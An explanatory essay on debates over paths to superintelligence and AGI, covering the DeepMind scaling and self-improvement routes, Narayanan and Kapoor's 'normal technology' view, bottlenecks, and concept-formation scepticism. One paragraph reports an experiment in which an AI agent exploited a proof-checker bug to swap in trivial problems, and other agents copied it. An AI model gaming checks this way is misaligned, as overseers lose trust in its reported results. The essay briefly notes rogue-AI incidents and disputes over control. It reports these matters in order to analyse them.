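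This theory supports the idea of a continuum for systems that people can build, since nothing in the formula marks out the human level. It also gives some reason to think that present methods could take AI far along that continuum. AIXI combines an excellent predictor with a planner, and predicting data well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. A huge model trained to predict internet text can therefore be seen as a rough approximation of AIXI's predictor, and engineers could add planning to it. Genewein and colleagues describe these arguments as neither complete nor conclusive.

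The theory doesn't show that anyone can build a superintelligence, or what one would cost. The paper compares it to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build an engine. This comparison is a little generous. An engineer can calculate the maximum efficiency of a heat engine from two temperatures and see how far a real engine falls short, but nobody can calculate AIXI's score or a person's exactly, so the formula can't be used to measure how far people are below the theoretical maximum.

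Another problem is that an average over all computable worlds may be a poor guide to performance in ours. K also depends on the choice of programming language. Hutter and Jan Leike proved in 2015 that an unlucky choice can make AIXI behave very badly, and that a suitable choice can push an ordinary agent's score close to the top or bottom of the scale. AIXI also can't consider a world that contains AIXI, because it only considers computable worlds and is not computable itself. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses this last problem. The DeepMind paper states that it doesn't use the score literally, and the rest of its argument depends little on it.

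### What computing power can and cannot add

The more practical reason to expect machines to pass the human level is that they can use resources that brains can't. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that grow with better or more plentiful computers:

- Faster input and output. Current models can already take in several books in seconds.
- Faster thinking, either by speeding up each step or by following many lines of thought at once.
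- Larger working memory and much more exact memorization.
- Freedom from any particular machine. A program can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running.
- Perfect copying, which includes everything the system has learned as well as its code.
- Shared experience. Copies can exchange recordings of what they did, and identical copies can even pool the adjustments that learning makes to their internal settings.

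Copying is probably the most important of these. Training a surgeon takes more than ten years, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. A lab could train one specialist AI, run a hundred thousand copies the next day, and switch them off when the work was done.

Digital minds have disadvantages too. Analog computation, which is closer to what brains do, could in principle use less energy. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep concepts partly because they communicate so slowly that they have to compress what they know. A machine that can transmit everything it knows may never need to compress it.

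The paper also describes limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Signals can't travel faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Some experiments have to run in real time. If no simulation is good enough, finding out what a drug does to a mouse over two years takes two years. Building things takes time and materials. Measurements have finite precision, which limits predictions of chaotic systems such as the weather. Some problems require more computation than anyone could perform, and others, such as deciding in general whether a program will ever stop, have no algorithm that solves them.

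We can infer little from these limits about what a superintelligence could do. Perfect chess requires a search far too large for any computer, but chess engines still beat every human because good approximations are enough. Nobody knows for which problems in medicine or physics approximations would also be enough. The paper therefore says only that superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and doesn't claim that it could cure ageing or restore the climate. *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, in the newsletter fasterplease, suggests that its authors privately expect more, given the ambitions of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. They may, but the argument for caution is sound either way.

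### Scaling and new paradigms

The most familiar route is to continue scaling, with larger models, more data, and more computation both in training and for each answer. Its main attraction is that researchers can fit a curve to past results and extend it. In a 2020 fit by OpenAI researchers, a model's prediction error fell by about 11% for each tenfold increase in computing power. Nobody can tell from such a curve which new abilities will come with the lower error, or when returns will diminish.

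Genewein and colleagues conclude that scaling needs better ideas as well as more chips. One argument for scaling is that learning is a search for a good explanation and planning is a search for a good action, so more computation should mean more intelligence. But brute-force search fails in almost every real problem. Strong chess engines, for example, examine only a tiny, well-chosen fraction of the possible games. Genewein and colleagues also report that giving a current model ever more time to think soon stops helping.

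The second route is a change in the technology. Developers currently train a large network to predict text, tune it in several stages, and then freeze its parameters. A frozen model can read new information, but it doesn't learn from its work the way an employee does. It is also relatively weak at long-term planning and at making decisions in unfamiliar surroundings. According to the paper, there is fairly broad agreement that present methods are not enough even for AGI.

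The paper distinguishes between evolutions of these methods and paradigm shifts. Letting a model continue to learn after release would be an evolution. So would replacing the transformer's attention mechanism, which needs four times as much computation when the text doubles in length, with one that needs only twice as much. A paradigm shift might mean hardware that imitates neurons, or systems that learn mainly by acting in an environment from the start. The paper predicts that paradigm shifts will happen only if the evolutions stop working. This route is almost impossible to forecast, because anyone who could describe the breakthrough in detail would already have worked out much of it.

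### Collectives of agents

The third route would lead to what Bostrom called collective superintelligence, in which many AI systems together solve problems that none could solve alone, much as the members of a research institute do. Even if individual systems never got much beyond the human level, a company with enough computing power could run millions of them, each working on its own part of a large problem. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI itself may first arrive as a society of agents instead of a single mind.

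Such a collective could work like a market, with agents bidding for tasks, or like a firm with unusually good communication. Large companies need layers of managers because the chief executive can't talk to every employee, but an AGI chief executive could exchange messages with all of its workers at once.

How much a collective gains depends on the task. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, even a million agents can finish it at most ten times faster than one agent. Some proofs and most software projects split up well, but a long chain of experiments, each depending on the last, does not. Human groups also benefit from members who know different things. Copies of one model have much less of this diversity, and nobody knows yet how much giving the copies different instructions can make up for it.

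Fast communication can also spread bad behaviour. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, who asked a group of agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures in a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others quickly copied the trick. Several agents then objected, tried to warn the organizers and started a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheats. The experiment shows that some agents in a group can start criticizing bad behaviour without being told to, but that this doesn't help much unless somebody acts on the criticism.

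### Three kinds of recursive self-improvement

The fourth route is recursive self-improvement, a term that usually suggests an AI system rewriting its own code. Genewein and colleagues describe three mechanisms, which they compare to the ways humans became more capable.

The first mechanism, called genetic improvement, changes an AI system's design, meaning its code, training method or chips. Humans can hardly change their genes, while an AI system's developers, or the system itself, can change its code in an afternoon. The second mechanism is memetic, or cultural, improvement, in which AI systems produce proofs, software and worked solutions that later systems learn from or use directly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, improved in this way. Its network suggested promising moves, a search examined them and found better ones, and the network then learned to imitate the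 results of the search. Each round gave the next search a better starting point without requiring a change to the design.

Cooperative improvement comes from specialization. When agents divide up the work, they save resources, which can support more agents and narrower specialities. In the paper's example, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food, however many physics books he owned. This mechanism may not be important for AI. Most of today's "specialist" agents are the same general model with different instructions, so the gains come mainly from working in parallel.

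Self-improvement is the most uncertain of the four routes. It could speed up until growth was faster than exponential, or it could fade after a few rounds, for example because nobody could check the improvements quickly enough. There is no precedent for estimating which will happen. But weak forms of self-improvement already exist, since AI systems help write research code and design chips.

### What ten years of growth would buy

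All four routes benefit from more effective compute, so its growth rate matters a lot. Genewein and colleagues assume that it grows tenfold each year, from factors of 2.5 for spending, 1.5 for hardware and 3 for algorithms, whose product of 11.25 is rounded down to 10. Over ten years, that compounds to a ten-billionfold increase, or 32-billionfold without the rounding. Someone who can run one copy of an AI system today could then run more copies than there are people on Earth.

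The authors make a second calculation for readers who doubt that spending can grow like this. Without the growth in spending, the factor is 1.5 × 3, or 4.5, which they round down to 4. A piece of AI work that needs $1 billion of computation today would then cost:

| After | Reduction at 4x a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 4,096-fold | About $244,000 |
| 8 years | 65,536-fold | About $15,000 |
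| 10 years | 1,048,576-fold | About $950 |

They call the result "cognitive industrialization", by analogy with what machines did to physical work. AI work would become a cheap standard product that people could buy from many suppliers. Programmers recently used AI to translate Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in less than two weeks. In this scenario, which only requires existing AI abilities to become cheaper, almost anybody could order a job like that for a few dollars.

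Prices have fallen even faster than this. According to studies cited in the paper, a fixed level of performance has become 5 to 13 times cheaper each year since 2023, though this is partly due to competition between suppliers. But more advanced models may need much more computation, and people may not be content with old ones. For example, a bank can't rely on last year's model to defend itself against attackers who use the latest one.

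The ten-billionfold figure is much harder to believe than the $950. Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year grows about 9,500-fold in a decade. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, much of it on data centres and chips. Starting from $400 billion, spending would pass today's annual world output of roughly $115 trillion in the seventh year and reach about $3,800 trillion in the tenth, more than thirty times that output. Even if only a tenth of the $400 billion went to AI hardware, the final figure would be about three times today's world output. The growth rate comes from a decade that began with little spending on AI, and it can't last once that spending is large.

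If spending stays flat, effective compute grows by a factor of 4.5 to the power of ten, or about 3.4 million. In a middle case, spending might grow 2.5-fold a year for three more years, to about $6 trillion or 5% of world output, and then stay flat. Effective compute would then grow by a factor of about 53 million. Ten billion is about 2,900 times the first figure and 190 times the second.

They may also be too high, because the factors are not independent. If Pachocki is right that new algorithms come mostly from whoever has the most computing power for experiments, the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms would end soon after spending stopped growing.

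The November essay has a more cautious estimate, which allows for physical and economic limits. According to the Russian summary *Что будет после AGI* (2026), the number of available agents could still grow more than a thousandfold by 2030 and more than a billionfold in a decade. At the rates above, a billionfold increase would require spending to grow about 300-fold, to roughly today's entire world output. With the paper's higher estimate for algorithms, a sixfold improvement each year instead of threefold, the number would grow 3.5-billionfold without any increase in spending. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve, which is one of the least certain numbers in the calculation. Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”* rightly calls these figures projections of trends, not firm predictions.

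### Seven bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues name seven things that could slow or stop progress and respond to each. They don't claim to know how serious any of them will be.

| Bottleneck | How it would slow progress | The authors' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Developers run out of good data | Systems can generate data, or learn from less |
| Resource demand | Money, chips and energy can't keep up | AI earns more, and research makes it more efficient |
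| Limits of neural networks | Present methods may never reach AGI | Researchers can extend or replace them |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | AI can supply much more research effort |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems can't form new concepts from raw data | Collectives may go beyond human level anyway |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can measure superhuman general ability well | AI can help to build and run the tests |
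| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and states may override them |

The data wall arises because larger models need more training data. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments in 2022 showed that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so four times the computation calls for twice the data. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, which means the data should double each year. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens. Doubling every year from there gives 240 trillion in 2028 and 480 trillion in 2029. The research group Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, so at that rate the text would run out before the end of the decade.

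Images and video would help somewhat, but people don't produce them fast enough either. AI systems can produce unlimited text, but its quality is a problem. When researchers repeatedly train models on the unfiltered output of earlier models, performance stops improving and can get worse, because errors accumulate and rare cases disappear.

The paper responds that developers don't have to train models on unfiltered output. A model can use extra computation on a problem, and developers can train the next model on only its best answers, much as AlphaZero learned from its own search. Systems can also gather experience in simulations. DeepMind's 2023 Adaptive Agent learned in a huge number of automatically generated tasks, and its training process selected the most useful recordings. The paper concludes that the need for data will probably slow progress but not fundamentally block it if developers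 can generate data about as fast as they add computing power.

This reply is convincing for games, mathematics and programming, where a computer can often tell a good answer from a bad one. Training practice also supports it, because the later stages, which often use artificial tasks, now take about as much computation as the original training on text, or more. The reply is weaker where no reliable check or simulator exists. Recordings of experts at work don't completely solve this problem, because they show what an expert did but often not what the expert knew at the time. A model that copies the actions may behave as if it had knowledge it lacks.

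Resource demand could be the harder problem. Besides money, scaling needs electricity, sites for data centres and a supply of advanced chips. The chips also have to exchange data, and as models grow, moving data can take longer than calculating with it, so each additional chip helps less. Data centres in orbit would reduce the demand for land and power on Earth, but according to the paper, rocket launches could damage the ozone layer and satellites could collide.

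Their main reply is that AI will help to pay for itself. This is plausible up to a point, but it conflicts with the idea of cheap cognitive work. If the price of a fixed piece of AI work falls fourfold a year, revenue stays the same only if customers buy four times as much of it each year. Suppliers can also sell new abilities at higher prices, and so far customers have wanted them. But to justify spending of $6 trillion a year, AI would have to earn about a tenth of what the world now pays in wages. This could happen, but it would be a very large economic change. Efficiency is the better reply, because it reduces how much AI has to earn.

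### Why they expect a series of changes

Genewein and colleagues doubt that AGI will bring a single large jump, because AI progress may continue to accelerate over the next few years. If it does, breakthroughs in many areas of science and technology could transform society several times, and the arrival of AGI would be only one point in that process. That point may also be hard to notice. Current models already surpass people at many tasks and do badly at others, so by the time a system reaches the median human level on most tasks, it will be far above that level on many. The changes also don't have to happen at the same time. Cheap copies of existing systems could transform office work before anyone builds an AGI, while a field that depends on slow experiments might change years after.

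The Google DeepMind researchers think progress is unlikely to stop exactly at the human level, since several of the bottlenecks would have to be impassable at once. They think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely either to level off before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence. However, they can't rule out runaway self-improvement, which could make the transition very quick.

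A smooth transition can still be fast. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it rises a thousandfold in three years. That growth might look much like a sudden jump to a government that takes three years to pass a law.

Having several routes also makes progress harder to control. *Что будет после AGI* reports Genewein's point that a limit on one route, such as a cap on computing power for training models, would not necessarily stop progress towards superintelligence. Developers could improve their algorithms or run larger collectives of the models they already had. A limit on the total supply of advanced chips would have a wider effect, because collectives need chips to run on and AI researchers need them for experiments. It would have the least effect on a new paradigm that needed far less computation, and nobody knows how to forecast new paradigms.

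## The view that there is no threshold to cross

Google DeepMind's researchers doubt that AGI will bring one sudden jump, but they still expect machine intelligence to determine much of what happens next. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI's effects depend mostly on what people do with a system after a lab has built it. If so, no level of ability, whether called AGI or superintelligence, will transform the world on the day a lab reaches it. Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, and applied it to AGI a month later in *AGI is not a milestone*.

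Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal" technologies can have very large effects. They include electricity, which changed almost every home and factory. Genewein and colleagues treat the view that AI is normal technology as a real possibility, but they summarize it as effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. Narayanan and Kapoor later admitted, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that it would not have told readers which worldview they were arguing against. Critics of the AI industry dislike the label too, and Watters (2026) rejected it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on AI in education.

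Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems far more advanced than today's, and say they don't know what comes after that. When GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, some readers took this as support for the essay, and Narayanan and Kapoor told them they had misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, they wrote, a breakthrough shouldn't count against it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore has little effect on their argument. This makes their view robust but hard to test, especially because they offer it as advice as well as a prediction, so if people lost control of an AI system, they could say that nobody had followed the advice.

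### Four stages between a model and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new ability to a changed society into four stages. The table shows them for an invented example, a system that reads X-rays.

| Stage | What happens | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A lab trains a model that finds tumours as well as a radiologist does | Data, computing power, ideas |
| Innovation | A company builds a product around it that works with hospital software | Testing on real patients |
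| Adoption | Radiologists learn when to trust it | Training and habit |
| Diffusion | Hospitals reorganize, and regulators and insurers rewrite their rules | Agreement among many organizations |

A better model mainly speeds up the top row. The other rows depend on people, so a model that is twice as good doesn't reach patients in half the time. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread. *AGI is not a milestone* points out that economic growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable for how long it lasted. Even at 2% a year, an economy doubles in 35 years. Sometimes people can't agree to install technology that already exists. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century equipment, although the costs of delays are obvious.

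The outside world may also slow invention. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars, which have to fail on real roads before their makers can correct the failures. The makers have to wait for those failures, and other people may not want to be part of the test.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to science too. They write that producing new findings isn't what holds science back, which, if true, would undermine the labs' main promise. The Riemann proof gives them some support. Levent Alpöge released it on a Friday, and by Saturday independent mathematicians had confirmed with several proof checkers that every step was valid. But according to the newsletter Understanding AI, mathematicians will probably spend months studying how the proof works. Nobody can say yet whether its ideas will help elsewhere. Still, the claim can't hold for every field,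 since people with a disease that nobody understands need a new finding most of all.

The argument is weakest for automated AI research, which OpenAI is betting on, because the first customer for an automated researcher is the lab that built it, and a lab needs no hospital board or regulator to approve a new research tool. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that data, computing costs and the habit of chasing fashionable ideas would still slow AI research down, and that improving a system's design can't remove obstacles outside the system. But they concede that they could be wrong about self-improvement, that it might cause some abrupt effects, and that the world should have early-warning systems for it. In their view, a definition of AGI doesn't help with this, since AGI and self-improvement could each exist without the other.

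### Why nobody may notice AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people wrongly picture AGI as being like the first atomic bomb, an obvious achievement with immediate effects. Nobody who saw the first nuclear explosion could doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, and within weeks the bomb had helped to end a war.

They group definitions of AGI by what each one measures, and find a problem with each kind. Some, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, measure AI's effect on work. But whether an AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which no laboratory test of the model can reveal. Other definitions ask whether a system understands and reasons as people do, and nobody knows how to observe that. Most definitions rely on test scores, which developers can raise without making the system more useful. They conclude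 that people will recognize AGI only in hindsight, if at all.

Some writers think artificial general intelligence is already here. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes an argument that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than current language models provide. If the argument is correct, people passed the threshold without noticing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

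A change can still be enormous without a start date. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but disputes that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies and therefore normal. This is a fair criticism of the label "normal", but a weaker objection to the practical claim that a company's announcement of AGI should not change anyone's plans.

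### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that "superintelligence" conflates capability and power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks people set it, while power is how much it can change in the world, which depends on what people connect it to. Amodei's description of "powerful AI", for example, includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, but also ordering materials and directing experiments, which the system can do only if someone gives it an account and a budget. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, quotes their complaint that reliance on such "slippery concepts" has clouded reasoning about advanced AI.

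They call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, partly because they don't regard human ability as fixed by biology. People are capable because of their tools, and AI is one of those tools, so better AI makes people more capable too. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the experts in their comparison to the tools of 2010, but someone deciding whether to hire a team of experts or a machine needs to compare the machine with experts who have AI.

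This led Narayanan and Kapoor to two testable predictions. They say AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good forecasting teams already get most of what the data can give and the rest is chance, whereas in chess extra calculation keeps finding better moves. The writer Scott Alexander replied that people did not evolve to make forecasts, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. An AI that raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers wouldn't refute the prediction about persuasion, because giving to charity isn't obviously against the donor's interests.

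A more serious problem with the distinction between capability and power is that hacking is a capability that produces access nobody granted. The two authors wrote in September 2025 that controlling AI without first solving alignment didn't seem particularly hard. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* refers to numerous security incidents in 2026 in which AI went rogue. These incidents make it difficult to call control easy, though they don't show that it is impossible.

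People can also hand over power without meaning to. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe AI systems that chief executives consult on most of their big decisions. The post argues that such a system would be AGI or very close to it. An executive who overrules the system only once a year may be in charge only in the legal sense.

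### Uneven ability

AI systems have very uneven abilities, which researchers call "jagged intelligence", whereas the usual sequence assumes that a system becomes about as good as people at most things and then much better. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes tests that Apple researchers published in 2025. The researchers added an irrelevant remark to simple arithmetic problems about picking kiwis, such as that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and all the models they tested did substantially worse. Those models are old now, but the article also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that there is no easy fix.

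Understanding AI suggests that AI models may eventually be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding planner has to work out what the couple want when they haven't quite said it, keep track of dozens of small commitments for a year, and notice that two of the guests can't sit together, but doesn't need to do any deep reasoning.

A system like that has no clear place in the sequence. It is better at mathematics than almost every human, but it might be worse at ordinary planning than the median adult and so fail Google DeepMind's test for AGI. It could then produce new science before it was an AGI. This has arguably already happened with problems people had already posed, since AI has produced new results on open mathematical problems while experts still dispute whether any system is an AGI.

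*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel co-wrote, concludes that if abilities don't rise together, a silly mistake does not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. An excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, is also weak evidence of how well the system would do on others. A sceptic therefore can't dismiss Astra because it misjudges what a user wants, and Wang can't infer from one proof that it could do almost everything else.

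The labs reply that the gaps keep closing. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on how fast they closed in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but in autumn 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

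By contrast, IBTimes UK reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of spreadsheet and report questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the errors were random, it would be right about 91% of the time on a single attempt, because 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.62. An employer probably wouldn't let someone who got one figure in eleven wrong send out reports unchecked. But the score doesn't show how quickly the gap is closing, and Patel's example comes from a subject in which a computer can mark the answers, so neither number settles whether AI will improve at planning as it has at mathematics.

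Uneven ability could also shorten the transition, because a system whose weakest abilities had only just reached the human level might already be close to superintelligence in the rest, leaving almost no stage in between. Unevenness is therefore a good argument against an orderly sequence of stages, but a much weaker one against superintelligence.

### Thorstad against the singularity

In a 2024 paper, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea that self-improving systems will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He says this would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and he gives several reasons to doubt that it will. Researchers use up the easy ideas first. One slow step, such as building a chip factory, can hold up a process even when every other step has become faster. Energy and materials run short. Extra computing power also tends to produce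 smaller and smaller gains in ability. In chess, a program's rating rises by roughly the same amount each time its computing power doubles, so a thousandfold increase in computing power raises the rating by only about ten of those steps. Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs strong evidence, and he finds the philosophical arguments for it too weak.

Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad and agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. Their best reply is that superintelligence doesn't require it. Growth could accelerate for a few years, slow down for the reasons Thorstad gives, and still leave machines well above human level. His objections apply to a singularity in the strict sense and don't establish where progress would stop.

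Patel disputes the point about easy ideas, arguing that AI research is rather like mathematics, where many discoveries are within reach of anyone persistent enough to try everything. METR also guesses, from unpublished Anthropic data, that AI caused about 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Noahpinion contrasts this with evidence that each unit of progress takes more effort than the last. Both could be true if AI research is getting harder but the labs are increasing their effort even faster.

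### AGI as a research goal

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their field's guiding goal. They say that the term makes people who want different things believe they agree, and that promising generality lets a lab put off saying what its system is for and how anyone would know it works. They would prefer researchers to name specific goals, pursue several of them, and involve other disciplines in choosing them. For example, a group that wants to detect malaria from blood samples can say how many cases its system misses, which is more definite than anything a group that wants AGI can say.

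One answer is to avoid the term AGI. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the two usually do this. They write instead about AI that is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems, and their warning doesn't depend on any earlier milestone. Another answer is that general systems have worked. Labs trained the same broad models for conversation, programming and mathematics, and the work on each seems to have helped the others. This supports generality as a method, but it doesn't address the complaint that a lab aiming for generality can't tell when it has finished or what the system should be used for.

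### What the words are worth

Many critics suspect that talk of AGI and superintelligence serves the people who do the talking. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology leaders who describe superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only ones who can make it safe. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, calls self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that futurists have used since the 1960s, and says the labs have no idea how to build a superintelligence. (Wang also rejects inevitability, although he works for one of the labs.)

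For several years, money did depend on the word AGI, because a declaration that AGI had been reached would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models. A later version of their agreement required independent experts to verify the claim, according to Fletcher and Khan. They also describe court filings in which Elon Musk claimed that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence. Accepting that claim would have helped Musk and hurt Microsoft. OpenAI had reasons both for and against declaring AGI, since a declaration would have freed it from Microsoft but also ended its largest investor's benefits. *Why there is no AGI* (2026), a personal newsletter, reports that the companies removed the AGI clause on 27 April 2026 and replaced it with a fixed date in 2032.

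Share offerings create a similar interest. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in 2025 that part of the value of AI companies rested on promises of AGI, which gives their leaders an enormous incentive to declare that a system is AGI. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, however, includes "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors, as Tom's Hardware notes. This could be read cynically as advertising how powerful the product is, but it may also just be legal caution, since companies use a prospectus to list almost anything investors might later sue over.

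The US government has since adopted "super intelligence" as its name for AI. On 22 September 2026, President Trump said that official American documents would use the term (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He complained that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. A week later he signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes this as an attempt to improve AI's image at a time when 73% of Americans in one poll would oppose AI data centres in their own community.

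Trump's order changes what federal agencies call AI, but it doesn't claim that any machine has surpassed people. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which applies "Super Intelligence" to whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set, so in federal correspondence the term now includes programs that recommend films. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition.

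On the day of the order, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and SpaceXAI and the president of OpenAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord covers internal controls and safety standards for the AI these companies build now, and Trump called it "morally binding" when a reporter asked whether it had legal force, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Tổng thống Mỹ đổi tên AI thành "siêu trí tuệ"*. Amodei, who had rejected the term AGI as imprecise, signed a document that uses a much less precise term. The United States also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that month, which Beijing's statement the next day called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

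The new usage has already caused confusion. When Wang wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to explain that he wasn't using the word as Trump does, to mean ordinary AI. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that a science programme from November 2025 uses super intelligence, and that America is in a race for it and intends to win. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there is no point at which a country wins this race. They expect knowledge of how to build AI to spread between countries within months, and the advantage to go to whichever country uses AI best over decades.

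Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, calls the new name "just marketing" in The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* He is probably right, but having a motive for making a claim doesn't make it false. A company has the same reasons to advertise its work whether or not it has built something extraordinary. Sceptics have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, plan to publish a book of their argument in 2027.

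Motives matter more when outsiders can't check a claim. Alpöge works for a company that was preparing to sell shares, and a famous proof may have helped its prospects. But anyone with enough computing power can run the proof through a checker, and the result doesn't depend on who paid for the work. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the internal measurements it used to decide that it had built a research intern.

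## The view that present systems cannot form new concepts

Other sceptics accept that AI can answer extremely hard questions, as some of them predicted, but doubt that it can invent the concepts and questions that change what a field studies. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so Claude started from a precise question and 167 years of mathematics about it. Isaac Newton had to work out what a force was before he could state a law about forces. If present systems can only work on questions that have already been stated, they could solve every listed open problem and then need people to think of new ones.

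### Wolf's good student

The best-known version of this argument comes from Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Wolf writes that he had always been a top student and was shocked to find himself a mediocre doctoral researcher. He could predict what examiners would ask, but he couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book, apart from useless variations on known theories. He thinks language models have the same limitation, and he expects "a country of yes-men on servers" rather than the country of geniuses that Amodei expects.

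Wolf blames the way developers train and test the models. A language model first learns to predict text that people have written, and then to give answers that people approve of. Tests such as Humanity's Last Exam consist of very hard questions whose answers the examiners already know. Nothing in this process rewards a model for deciding that the textbooks are wrong, as Copernicus did when he put the sun at the centre. In discovery, as in art, people want the most interesting result rather than the most likely one, Wolf told Fortune (2025).

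Two of Wolf's examples are weaker than they look. Einstein did fail the entrance exam in Zurich, but he was 16, two years below the usual age, and did very well in mathematics and physics. Biologists first noticed CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but only demonstrated their role in bacterial immunity in 2007, whereas Wolf says scientists had regarded CRISPR as an immune system since the 1980s before anyone thought of using it to edit genes. The gene-editing paper followed five years after the 2007 finding, when other researchers were already editing genes with different proteins. Using CRISPR this way was a brilliant idea, but it applied a newly understood tool to an existing goal, which is the kind of idea an AI system with broad knowledge of the literature might produce.

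Training has also changed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that passed a check. A correct proof earns a reward even if nobody expected it, so Wolf's complaint is now much less convincing for mathematics and programming. It still applies to questions that no program can check, such as whether a topic is worth ten years of work.

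### The abstraction barrier

Better rewards might solve Wolf's problem, but they would not remove the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis that Genewein and colleagues credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. People formed the concept of force by pushing, dropping and measuring things over many generations, and language models get it already formed from what those people wrote. Lerchner argues that symbols in a computer have meaning only because somebody with experience of the world assigned it. For example, a high voltage in a chip counts as a 1 because engineers decided so. A computer can rearrange such symbols, but in his view it can't discover a fundamentally new one, because that takes an agent who experiences physical reality and can map it to symbols and back.

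If he is right, AI's superhuman results come from speed and memory. Rapidly rising test scores would then show that AI is mastering what people already know and can verify, not that it will soon go beyond that knowledge. Recursive self-improvement might also slow to the pace of ordinary science, since a new concept is useful only if it improves predictions about the real world.

According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), Lerchner's main target is the claim that AI systems can be conscious. Whether they can form new concepts is a separate question, because a machine with no conscious experience could still find a quantity that improves its predictions, and people might then find the same quantity useful. To rule this out, Lerchner must also assume that only experience can produce new concepts, which is the point in dispute. A more modest version of the view, which doesn't need this assumption,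 is that today's models have learned mostly from text and have had little practice in extracting concepts from raw measurements.

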